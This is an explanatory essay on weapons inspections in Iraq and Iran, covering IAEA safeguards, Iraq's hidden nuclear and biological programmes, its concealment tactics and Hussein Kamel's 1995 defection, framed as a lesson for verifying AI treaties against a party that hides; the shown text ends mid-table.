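# Weapons inspections in Iraq and Iran, and what they show about verifying a party that hides

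## What the inspectors had to verify and the powers they had

Weapons inspectors check sites and records to establish whether a state has kept a promise not to possess certain weapons. In Iraq, from 1991 to 2003, teams from the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that checks civilian nuclear programmes worldwide, searched for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In Iran, the IAEA has tried for more than two decades to establish what unreported nuclear work the government did. Both governments hid part of what they had done. Inspectors missed some large programmes and uncovered others, and in 2003 the United States and Britain overrode them and went to war over Iraqi weapons that no longer existed.

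Both cases raise the question of whether an outside institution can establish the truth about a capable party that is working to hide it. People who study AI safety cite them because of the adversarial-agent objection that institutional safeguards catch carelessness but fail against a capable party that plans around them. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) saw grounds for qualified optimism about verifying an AI treaty in the nuclear record. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI-policy researcher Miles Brundage concluded from Iran that an IAEA for AI, even if necessary, would not be sufficient.

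### Ordinary safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to forgo nuclear weapons and to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the system of declarations, accounting and inspections by which the agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Iran's agreement has been in force since May 1974. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 states had such an agreement in 2024.

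The state first sends the IAEA a declaration of how much uranium and plutonium it holds, in what form and where, along with the design of every plant that handles the material. The agency uses the designs to choose where to measure. Inspectors then visit, count the stock, take samples, read the operating records and compare what they find with the declaration. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, gives the examples of cameras over the ponds that hold reactors' spent fuel and seals on reactor parts; inspectors return regularly to collect the recordings and check whether anyone has broken a seal.

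Inspectors account for nuclear material much as a shop takes stock. They take the amount at the last count, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there now. This is called the material balance, and anything missing from it is unaccounted for. Some discrepancy is normal in a plant that processes uranium as a powder or a gas, because no measurement is exact, and a cheat can try to pass off a theft as measurement error. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists this trick and others, including falsifying the books, tampering with cameras, borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and obstructing inspectors' access. Even the ordinary safeguards system was therefore designed with deliberate cheating in mind, though its designers expected it mostly at the sites on the list.

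What a bomb-maker would need determines how much material the IAEA worries about and how quickly it wants to notice a loss. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for processing losses. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from 20% upwards, and weapons-grade uranium is around 90%.

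In June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This is consistent with the warning by the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, that the material could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

How often inspectors need to check material depends on how quickly a state with everything else ready could turn it, once stolen, into finished metal bomb parts. The glossary estimates seven to ten days for highly enriched metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, and three to twelve months for uranium below 20%. An inspector who came once a year could find the highly enriched stock gone and the bomb parts long finished. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) explains that the agency aims to detect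 the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched material within a month. Inspectors should therefore verify such a stock every month, but they have been unable to do so in Iran since June 2025, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

### Correctness and completeness

All of these checks start from the state's declaration, which can be incorrect, meaning that something in it is untrue, or incomplete, meaning that it omits something the state should have declared. Stocktaking is a strong test of correctness but a very weak test of completeness.

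Suppose a state declares three plants and conceals a fourth. Inspectors measure the material at the three and find that it matches the records. They would get the same result if the fourth plant did not exist, and measuring more often or with better instruments would not change that. The accounts would show a shortfall only if the hidden plant took uranium from the declared ones, so a state that wants to avoid detection needs a separate supply. The comprehensive agreements left room for one, because their accounting procedures do not apply to uranium still in mines and ore-processing works.

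The original rules also required a state to send the agency the design of a new plant only 180 days before it brought in nuclear material, so a state could lawfully spend years building and equipping an enrichment plant without telling the agency. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that directs the agency, moved the deadline to when a state decides to build. This rule, known as "modified Code 3.1", recurs in Iran's disputes with the agency. Iran accepted it in 2003 and stopped applying it in February 2021, which the agency says Iran had no right to do on its own.

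A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. But Baker found that in practice governments had built the system around declared facilities, and that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The IAEA was forced to change after Iraq came close to building a bomb under safeguards without the agency noticing. In 1993 the agency began a programme to strengthen its methods, known as 93+2, and in 1995, according to a timeline by the US Department of Energy (2021), its Board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures needed legal authority that the agency did not have, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model text to supply it, the Additional Protocol.

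A state that brings an Additional Protocol into force has to report much more, including its uranium mines and ore plants, which closes part of the gap in supply. It also has to let inspectors into places outside its declared nuclear plants, under a procedure called complementary access. The protocol makes it politically far easier to follow up a lead on a suspect site. But according to Baker, getting a lead still depends a good deal on luck, the agency's own limited information, and the tips that national intelligence services choose to give it.

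The Additional Protocol changes what the IAEA is prepared to state publicly. Where a protocol is in force and a wide review finds nothing troubling, the agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. In 2024 it did so for 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol. For another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material. Even the broader conclusion rests on an absence of evidence. In its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the IAEA reports that it "found no indication" of diversion or undeclared production. Baker counted no known major failure of safeguards under the Additional Protocol up to 2023. That is encouraging, but a failure to detect a secret programme could itself have gone unnoticed.

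The protocol is also voluntary. Iran signed one in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the terms provisionally until February 2006. According to Hiroshima for Peace, it did so again from January 2016, when the 2015 nuclear agreement took effect, until February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) said in June that until Iran applies the terms again, the agency will be unable to give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material.

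### What resolution 687 imposed on Iraq

Iraq came under a different kind of inspection regime after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and a coalition led by the United States drove it out. The UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April 1991 by twelve votes to one, with two abstentions. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state without that state's consent. Iraq had to give up all chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km, and all nuclear weapons work and weapons-usable material, along with the factories and laboratories behind them. It had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of all of these, and afterwards it had to accept open-ended monitoring to prevent it from starting again.

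The decisive part of the mandate let inspectors visit sites that Iraq had not declared if they suspected them. They were to work from Iraq's declarations "and the designation of any additional locations" by their own commission. Under ordinary safeguards, the inspected state had in effect decided which sites inspectors could visit.

The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles, and gave nuclear matters to the IAEA, which formed a special Action Team. UNSCOM kept the right to designate undeclared sites for both bodies, so the nuclear inspectors depended on it for access to places Iraq had not reported. Governments lent UNSCOM its staff and paid them. This brought in expertise quickly but later gave Iraq grounds to call the commission an arm of foreign intelligence. In 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring,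 Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), while the Action Team kept its nuclear role. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees and worked in Iraq from late 2002 until the war of 2003.

This arrangement was unusual. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, compared inspection clauses in past treaties and found that states inspect each other in 95% of two-party agreements, while 47.4% of multilateral ones use inspectors from an institution. Some of those institutions were created by the treaty and others already existed; Iraq had one of each. But states negotiate and sign treaties, whereas Iraq had negotiated nothing, according to an article in The Conversation, and accepting the terms was the condition for ending the fighting.

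Inspectors in Iraq could arrive without notice and examine whatever they judged relevant. Their powers are usually summed up as access "anywhere at anytime", a fair description of the mandate, though the phrase is not in resolution 687. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the commission's own retrospective, notes that the mandate also called for respect for Iraq's rights and sovereignty, which left room for argument about military, security and presidential premises. It adds that the design assumed Iraq would cooperate fully, declaring what it had so that the UN could check and destroy it. Many Council members and inspectors thought the job might be over within a year. UNMOVIC doubted that anyone would use such sweeping powers as a model again, since they resulted from a military defeat.

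Sanctions backed up the inspections. The UN had banned nearly all trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. Resolution 687 exempted food and medicine, but other countries could not freely buy Iraqi goods, above all oil, until the Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. The inspectors could not lift the ban themselves, but the Council relied on their findings, so a doubt about missiles or nerve agent in a technical report could help keep the restrictions on Iraq's exports in place.

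Under the NPT, by contrast, a state starts in good standing, and the IAEA Board has to find it in non-compliance before it faces a penalty. The Board may then report the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions if its members agree. The Council passed six resolutions against Iran between 2006 and 2010, ended them under the 2015 agreement, and has treated them as back in force since September 2025. Iran says their return has no legal basis.

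| | Iraq from April 1991 | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Security Council resolution 687, binding under Chapter VII of the UN Charter | Safeguards agreement under the NPT, in force since 1974; Additional Protocol signed in 2003, applied only in 2003–2006 and 2016–2021 |
| Powers | Inspectors name their own sites, arrive without notice, and remove or destroy banned items | Inspectors check declared material and plants; wider access only while Iran applies the Additional Protocol |
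| Penalty | Trade embargo already in place, until the Council agrees that Iraq has disarmed | None until the Board finds non-compliance; the Security Council may then impose sanctions |

### Two ways to be wrong

An inspector can wrongly conclude that nothing is hidden (a false negative) or that something is (a false positive). A customs officer makes the first mistake by waving through a suitcase with drugs sewn into the lining, and the second by arresting a traveller because the lining of an empty suitcase feels thick. Telling the officer to be more suspicious will reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. To reduce both, the officer needs better information, such as X-ray images.

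The two regimes treated unanswered questions differently, which affected the mistake each was likely to make. Under ordinary safeguards, an unanswered question has little consequence for the state until the Board acts, so a patient cheat can leave questions open for years. Under resolution 687, the embargo on Iraq stayed in place while such questions remained. Iraq had to show that it had nothing left, and UNMOVIC later judged that proving such a negative is very difficult for any country and in many cases impossible. A government that had destroyed its weapons but could not document it would look to inspectors much like one that still had them.

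## Iraq's hidden nuclear programme and the secret destruction of 1991

Before the 1991 war, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, and found the declared material in order. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists had been developing ways to enrich uranium since 1982. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the whole effort may have cost $5–10 billion and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Thorne, Jay Davis and David Kay were among the inspectors who uncovered the programme after the war.

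This was a huge false negative, though the inspectors had not been careless. As Davis and Kay point out, the IAEA safeguarded declared material and not whole sites, so its staff had no routine reason to enter the laboratories next door. The agency could call for a special inspection of a suspect site, but it had never done so anywhere, and there is no record that any NPT member asked for one in Iraq. The IAEA's directors would probably have turned down a tip from a spy agency, because they had a policy of not working with intelligence services.

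The accounts balanced because Iraq had a separate supply of nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some from Iraq's own phosphate ore, as a by-product of making fertiliser. Iraq also cheated on a small scale inside a reactor that the inspectors did check. Its staff put uranium into a model fuel bundle meant only for display, irradiated it, and extracted about 3 grams of plutonium. The inspectors missed this, although the amount was a tiny fraction of a significant quantity.

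### A method that analysts had written off

Iraq's main route to a bomb was electromagnetic isotope separation. A machine called a calutron gives charged uranium atoms a fixed energy and fires them through a strong magnetic field, which bends their path into an arc. The arc's radius grows with the square root of the atom's mass, so uranium-238 swings about 0.6% wider than uranium-235. In Iraq's larger machines, which had a radius of one metre, the difference was roughly 6 mm, enough to catch the two streams in separate pockets. IAEA inspectors estimated that one machine might yield only a gram of highly enriched uranium a day, so a weapons plant needs dozens of them and a great deal of electricity.

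The United States used calutrons in the Manhattan Project, then dropped them for a more economical process. Western analysts studying Iraq were thinking of centrifuges. Davis and Kay call the neglect of calutrons a major error by national intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts, all of whom had judged the method by its performance in the 1940s. Iraq started from the Manhattan Project's published data, added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-aided manufacturing, and designed its machines to run more than half the time. It also had cheap hydroelectric power to spare. Any research laboratory could buy the components without a special licence, although Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities Iraq bought should have raised questions.

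In an account on the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the physicist André Gsponer wrote that he discovered in 1979 that Iraq intended to use calutrons. If so, at least one person knew of the plan more than a decade before any inspector acted on the information.

Iraq also designed its enrichment plants to escape notice in overhead imagery. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, describes how Iraqi engineers studied plants abroad so they could leave out the features that photo-interpreters look for. The main plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris, had no security fence because it stood inside a military exclusion zone, and no visible power supply because its electricity came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away. Iraq ordered the giant iron cores for the magnets from a European foundry as rough castings and machined them to shape at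 home. It was building a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat, in the north.

The Americans learned that Tarmiya was important largely by accident. Analysts had thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying equipment out. This convinced the Americans that the site mattered, and they destroyed both plants in large raids.

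By then Tarmiya had eight first-stage calutrons running and seventeen being assembled, in a hall designed for seventy. The running machines had made about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4%, far short of weapons grade. At full design output, the plant would have produced 15–30 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, which Davis and Kay considered enough for one or two bombs. By the IAEA's significant quantity, it would have been enough for one at most. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a first bomb, but they did not know whether it could have got all seventy machines working as intended.

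### From the first declaration to the convoy

The Security Council adopted resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. A document dated the next day contains instructions from a "high-level Committee" to Al Atheer, the plant where Iraq meant to design and build its bomb, on how to hide its work. Inspectors first read the document in 1995, among the papers that came to light after Hussein Kamel, the former head of Iraq's arms industry, defected. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008), the text of an UNSCOM briefing from the late 1990s, cites it against Iraq's claim that Kamel had organised the concealment on his own. The date supports UNSCOM's view that deception was state policy from the start.

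In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any weapons-usable nuclear material, although the IAEA already had records of Iraq's highly enriched reactor fuel. In a second, on 27 April, Iraq admitted to having the safeguarded material. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation of IAEA reports by the Federation of American Scientists, the second declaration listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and one uranium-ore plant. It left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer and the centrifuge sites.

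The first inspectors arrived in mid-May. Iraqi staff helped them measure the declared fuel and showed them the pits in farmland where they had buried some of it during the bombing. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) records that the team confirmed all the declared material. But the electricity supply did not fit Iraq's account. One physics building at Tuwaitha had a 7.4-megawatt supply, far more than its declared work needed. Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, had a supply of more than 100 megawatts in its main hall and none of the metal-shaping and coil-winding equipment such a factory uses.

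Better leads came from outside the inspections. While the first team was still in Iraq, a defector fled the country and claimed to have worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. American analysts had been puzzling over images of large saucer-shaped objects, and a human source, perhaps the defector, helped identify them as magnets. Veterans of the Manhattan Project's calutrons studied the first team's photographs of Tarmiya. As soon as that team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects they had buried outside Tuwaitha and carting them away.

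A second team went in on 22 June to find the magnets. The next day it reached an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, where it photographed crates through the fence and heard heavy machinery starting up. The guards refused to let the inspectors in that day and again on 25 June. When the inspectors entered on 26 June, the place was empty. The Security Council met that evening. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991) records the French delegate's complaint that four days had been lost in which Iraq could have removed the traces.

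On 28 June the team arrived without warning, whereas Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of every earlier inspection attempt. Tucker reports that American satellites had followed the trucks to a military transport compound at Fallujah, and that UNSCOM's headquarters passed the location to the team over a secure link. The guards again refused entry, but they let some inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred vehicles leaving by the back. Two inspectors drove round through village markets to catch up. The crews had left in such a hurry that much of the equipment was uncovered and several trucks had stalled. Iraqi soldiers fired into the air, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991), but the inspectors kept their film.

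Davis and Kay believed this was the first no-notice inspection in arms control. When the inspectors asked to see the convoy, Iraq assembled a different one and let them inspect it for two days, which confirmed that it did not carry what they had photographed. UNSCOM's briefing places the photographs at Abu Ghraib, but the IAEA's report, written within two weeks of the Fallujah visit, dates that visit to 28 June.

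The equipment had gone, but because of the photographs Iraq could no longer deny that it existed. The Council sent the heads of the IAEA and UNSCOM to Baghdad. On 30 June the Iraqi government formed a committee under Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, to decide what to do about the weapons and material it had kept back. Iraq admitted this in 1996. It told the IAEA that one of the committee's tasks was to "reduce the effect of NPT violation to the minimum", though it later denied that the committee had been an established body. On 7 July Iraq declared three methods of enrichment, along with the uranium and the plutonium, but still maintained that it had complied with the NPT.

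### The files in Baghdad

Iraq continued to deny any work on a bomb. Its weapons programme went under the name Petrochemical Project 3, and the staff had been moving its papers around since the inspections began. At site after site the inspectors found almost no documents. In September Kay followed a lead from intelligence agencies and took 45 specialists to Baghdad to look for the files.

At dawn on 23 September the inspectors entered a design centre and found reports on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back by force and held them for about six hours. Iraq later said that it had used that time to catalogue the papers and remove any that came from the group working on the weapon. The inspectors still had enough to prove that Al Atheer was for developing nuclear weapons.

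The next morning they searched the programme's headquarters, across the street from hotels where inspectors had been staying for months. They found personnel and procurement records, and some inspectors left the building with documents and hard disks under their clothes. Iraqi forces then demanded the papers back and held the team in the car park for four days, in front of international television cameras. The inspectors photographed some of the papers and read others over the telephone to their own headquarters, so seizing the originals would no longer have kept the contents secret. The two sides agreed that both could copy the files, and about 70,000 pages went to Vienna.

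In mid-October Iraq acknowledged that it had done research on a weapon, and a week later that it had built Al Atheer partly for that purpose. A defector and satellite imagery had exposed the enrichment work, but Iraq's own documents established that it intended to build a bomb. A calutron can enrich uranium for a reactor as well as a weapon, whereas a progress report on a bomb's detonators is hard to explain except as part of a weapons programme.

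### How Iraq hid the programme

Iraq could hide equipment by moving it by truck as long as the inspectors gave notice, but this put the magnets on open roads where aircraft and satellites could see them. Cover stories worked less well on specialists. Iraq described one workshop near Tuwaitha first as a truck-repair depot and then as a machine shop, but neither would have needed the workshop's power and cooling, and one of its cranes was strongly magnetised.

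Cleaning the sites was more effective. Iraqi crews burned records, painted floors to spoil samples and scattered rubble from elsewhere over the ruins. After the first inspection they levelled two buildings at Tuwaitha with what the IAEA called inexplicable care. This drew attention to the buildings but made it much harder to establish what had happened inside. After two visits, the inspectors believed Tarmiya had never operated, although eight calutrons had been running there. Iraq also demolished its laboratory for enriching uranium chemically so completely that, as of 1992, the inspectors could not determine how far that work had gone.

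Iraq's most damaging tactic was to sacrifice part of the programme to protect the rest, which Tucker calls "cheat and retreat". Iraqi officials tried to find out how much the inspectors knew, admitted that much, and presented each admission as complete. In its declaration of 7 July, Iraq disclosed the calutrons, which the inspectors had already photographed, but concealed the weapon design work and the true location of the centrifuge laboratory. An inspector who found that such a declaration matched his own intelligence might take this as confirmation, when Iraq had only told him what he already knew. The UN agencies therefore stopped revealing all their information. Davis and Kay noticed that the centrifuges Iraq handed over were much cruder than the materials it admitted buying, and in 1992 they suspected a hidden site. IAEA reports later named a centrifuge facility at Al Rashdiya that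 Iraq had left out of its declarations.

### The unilateral destruction

In July 1991 the United Nations mission to Baghdad reported that the three other inspection teams had no complaints about access. But in April Iraq had understated its missiles and chemical weapons and concealed its biological weapons entirely. In July it secretly destroyed much of what it had failed to declare. UNSCOM understood that the committee of 30 June had decided to do this. Destroying the weapons in secret spared Iraq from admitting that its April declaration had been false.

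Iraq told UNSCOM about the destruction in March 1992. It said that no documents existed because the operation had been secret, and it asked the inspectors to take its word. UNMOVIC later wrote that Iraq had destroyed supporting documents along with the weapons, and that this essentially ruled out a full accounting.

Suppose a state acquired 100 missiles, fired 60 in a war, handed over 10, and says it blew up the other 30 in the desert. Inspectors dig up the site and identify the remains of 22, so the material balance leaves eight unaccounted for. Those eight may be in fragments too small to count, or the state may have hidden them. Records of serial numbers, written orders and lists of what each truck carried could settle the question, but if the state has burned these documents, it cannot prove its claim even if the claim is true. More digging may account for some of the eight but not all.

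UNSCOM had good reason not to accept Iraq's word, because Iraq had also used the secret destruction as cover for keeping equipment. It diverted tools and parts for making Scud missile engines, which were delivered in July 1991 to the villa outside Baghdad of Major Izzadin al-Majid, a Special Republican Guard officer. They stayed there until the Guard moved them in March 1992, the same month Iraq said it had accounted for everything. UNSCOM learned of this from sources other than Iraq.

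When pressed about the villa, Iraq said that the parts came from Al Alam, a dry riverbed north of Tikrit. It said it had taken about ten truckloads of missile equipment there to blow up. But UNSCOM counted more than 100 vehicles at the site between 1 and 7 July, the week after the inspectors photographed the convoy. The vehicles stayed until 18 July and then dispersed, and nobody observed any destruction until 22 July. Iraq denied UNSCOM's account.

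UNSCOM searched government and security offices around Tikrit and found no paperwork for a movement on that scale. But it learned that convoys controlled by Special Security, one of Iraq's security services, could pass checkpoints without documents, so the missing paperwork was consistent with both accounts. The vehicle count is good evidence that Iraq's story was wrong, but much weaker evidence of hidden weapons, because the briefing does not establish what the vehicles carried and UNSCOM never found their loads. Gaps like this in the evidence remained for years and contributed to the mistaken finding in 2002–2003 that Iraq still had weapons.

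### What the IAEA changed

In Iraq the IAEA dropped its objection to using intelligence and began to choose sites from satellite images and informants' reports. From 1992 it phased in a monitoring system that no longer depended on the state's list of sites and was fully working by August 1994. FAS records that inspectors arrived unannounced, including at places nobody had inspected before, and interviewed staff at work. They also used environmental sampling, wiping surfaces and analysing microscopic particles to learn what material had been handled there. Enrichment leaves behind uranium with unusually little uranium-235, so the particles can reveal past enrichment even in a stripped building. The inspectors also sampled air, water and plants to look for sites they did not know about.

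Outside Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency still needed its members' consent for the reforms that Iraq's programme prompted, including the Additional Protocol and an earlier deadline for reporting new nuclear facilities.

The IAEA also became more careful about what it concluded from a clean inspection. By 1998 it had found no sign that Iraq could still make any useful amount of weapons material, but it warned that this did not prove nothing was left. It thought it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and samples of important components.

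## Iraq's biological weapons and the defection of Hussein Kamel, 1991 to 1995

Iraq admitted to its calutrons in July 1991 but denied for another four years that it had made biological weapons. Its declarations of April and May 1991 listed no biological facilities, materials or activities. In August it acknowledged that a laboratory at Salman Pak had done some military research on bacteria, but said the work had gone no further. The first biological inspection team went there that month and found that bombing had wrecked the laboratories. In March 1995 Iraq still maintained that the whole effort was ten people doing defensive research.

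Iraq had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, mainly at Al Hakam, a plant it built for the purpose in 1988. UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) reports that Iraq decided after the war to remove all evidence of the programme but keep the remaining buildings, equipment and materials. By Iraq's account, crews cleaned the sites between June and August 1991, before the first biological team arrived. When inspectors first saw Al Hakam, it was a civilian factory making, or trying to make, yeast for animal feed. It kept operating until 1995 and expanded during that time.

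The disguise worked because staff at the plant were in fact trying to make feed. Much of the equipment that grows yeast can also grow bacteria for a weapon, so inspectors could not tell from it what Iraq had been doing. They noted that several plants could serve either purpose but found no conclusive evidence of weapons work. They also followed up tips about underground facilities and found none matching the descriptions. UNSCOM's later monitoring system had to cover 79 biological sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995).

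### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Iraq's denial of a biological weapons programme broke down over its purchase of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria that hospitals use in small amounts to identify infections. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public inquiry into the 2003 war, UNSCOM reviewed the biological programme in autumn 1994 and tried to account for the equipment and growth medium Iraq had acquired. It needed import figures from sources outside Iraq, whose records Iraq could not destroy, so in December it asked a handful of governments what they knew about sales. Intelligence experts cited by JTA, a Jewish news agency, said Israel supplied copies of papers on the sale of ten tons of growth medium by a British company, Oxoid.

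In its report to the United Nations Security Council of 10 April 1995, UNSCOM compared Iraq's imports of growth medium with its hospitals' needs. An Iraqi state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year. The 1988 imports would have lasted them nearly two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years, in which time the hospitals would have used a tonne at most. UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes still in storage, and the other 17 tonnes were missing.

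Iraq called the size of the order a one-off mistake. It said that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to hospitals around the country in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, in the uprisings after the war. UNSCOM found problems with almost every part of this story:

- The medium had come in drums of 25 to 100 kg. Hospitals normally get it in packages of a kilogram or less, because it spoils quickly once opened.
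- The order left out the kinds that hospitals use most.
- By Iraq's account, none of it had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad.
- Iraq had not sent the looted hospitals any replacement, although it had tonnes of the same medium in store.
- The state had bought more in large packages after 1988, while the Ministry of Health went on ordering its usual small quantities.
- Iraq produced documents to show the deliveries, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

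UNSCOM examined Al Hakam in the same way. The plant's design included expensive air filters suited to work with infectious material, which a feed factory does not need. A potential supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratory building. Iraq denied this, and when UNSCOM asked for the ventilation plan, Iraq said it had lost that page. Iraq claimed Al Hakam would be one of the largest factories of its type in the world but could not produce any public announcement of the project. It had also falsified the destination of equipment it bought for the plant. UNSCOM concluded there was a high risk that Iraq had bought these items, and used some of them, to make biological weapons.

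No inspector had found a weapon, but the medium could not have been for hospitals alone. To use up 17 tonnes in five years, hospitals would have needed 17 times the amount that Iraq declared. Although UNSCOM considered Iraq's figures imprecise, the gap was wide enough to allow for considerable error. An enormous blunder was still possible, but Iraq had to explain the surplus, and inspectors could check its explanation. A balance of this kind can prove that a state is lying about what it bought, but it cannot show whether the state used the material to make weapons, threw it away or stored it.

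### What Iraq's leaders said in private

Saddam Hussein's government recorded many of its meetings, and American forces captured the recordings after the 2003 invasion. The Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with the Revolutionary Council* (1995) is a transcript of a discussion on 2 May 1995, three weeks after UNSCOM published its calculation. One speaker, evidently the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Saddam that UNSCOM's conclusion was correct, that "we did actually produce biological weapons" and that the medium had been for this purpose.

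Aziz then gave much the same argument as UNSCOM. The Ministry of Health might use 200 kg in a year but not 37 tons, the figure he gave for the imports. The inspectors had seen how efficiently Iraq had built its military programmes, so they would not believe it had bought that much by mistake. He said that Iraqi staff had worked so hard after 1991 to erase the evidence that UNSCOM had closed the biological file, and had reopened it only when it learned of the purchases. A speaker who appears to be Saddam remarked that the purchases were easier to discover because Iraq had bought the materials from the West.

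Another speaker, a "Lt Gen Hussein", was evidently Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the arms industry. He complained that every concession to the inspectors led to another demand, and recommended that Iraq "start trouble with them". Fox News reported that on another recording Kamel explained how Iraq was withholding information from the inspectors. He defected three months after the May meeting.

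The recordings also support Iraq's claim that it no longer had the weapons. Saddam and his aides repeatedly reminded each other that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, according to an Associated Press article in the newspaper Dawn. Saddam told party members on 19 June 1995 that Iraq had no biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, according to a summary of the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba'ath Party Members* (1995). These conversations are better evidence than Iraq's public denials, because the men were also admitting to each other what they had lied about. They are not conclusive, since subordinates could have misled Saddam.

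### From the July admission to the chicken house

By then Iraq was trying to trade cooperation on biological weapons for an end to sanctions. Aziz told Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, that Iraq would deal with the biological question in late June if the inspectors first closed the chemical, missile and nuclear files. Ekeus did not close them, but the United Nations' *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), dated 20 June, moved closer to doing so. It stated that UNSCOM was "confident that it has a good overall picture" of the chemical weapons programme and had essentially finished accounting for the missiles.

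On 1 July Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive biological programme and produced agents in bulk at Al Hakam. It denied having filled bombs or warheads with them. Later that month it threatened to stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August. On 4 August it repeated the denial in a written declaration to Ekeus. UNSCOM's experts had seen a draft and strongly advised Iraq not to submit it. They suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and medium use to account for the missing 17 tonnes.

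Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August and reached Amman, the capital of Jordan, the next day. He had been feuding with Saddam's eldest son, Uday, and feared for his own safety, according to Frontline's *a defector's revelations*. On 13 August Iraq invited Ekeus back, claiming it had discovered that Kamel had ordered staff to hide important information from the inspectors and Aziz. The next day Aziz withdrew the ultimatum. On 17 August Iraq disowned its declaration of 4 August and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

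Ekeus complained publicly on 20 August that Iraq had still not handed over any documents. As his team was preparing to leave, an Iraqi general asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at the Haidar farm, which the general said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house the inspectors found boxes containing well over half a million pages, along with microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and some banned components. Most of the papers concerned the nuclear programme.

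Iraq then admitted that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack their most important papers and hand them to the security services. This did not fit the claim that Kamel had concealed everything on his own. UNSCOM doubted that the boxes held everything those services had collected. The records of the arms industry's headquarters were missing, as were the Defence Ministry's archives. Barton Gellman, who covered UNSCOM for the *Washington Post*, told Frontline that in each field Iraq had held back something important, and usually the most important thing.

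### What accounting forced out and what the defection added

| | Iraq's position on 4 August 1995 | What emerged after Kamel defected |
|---|---|---|
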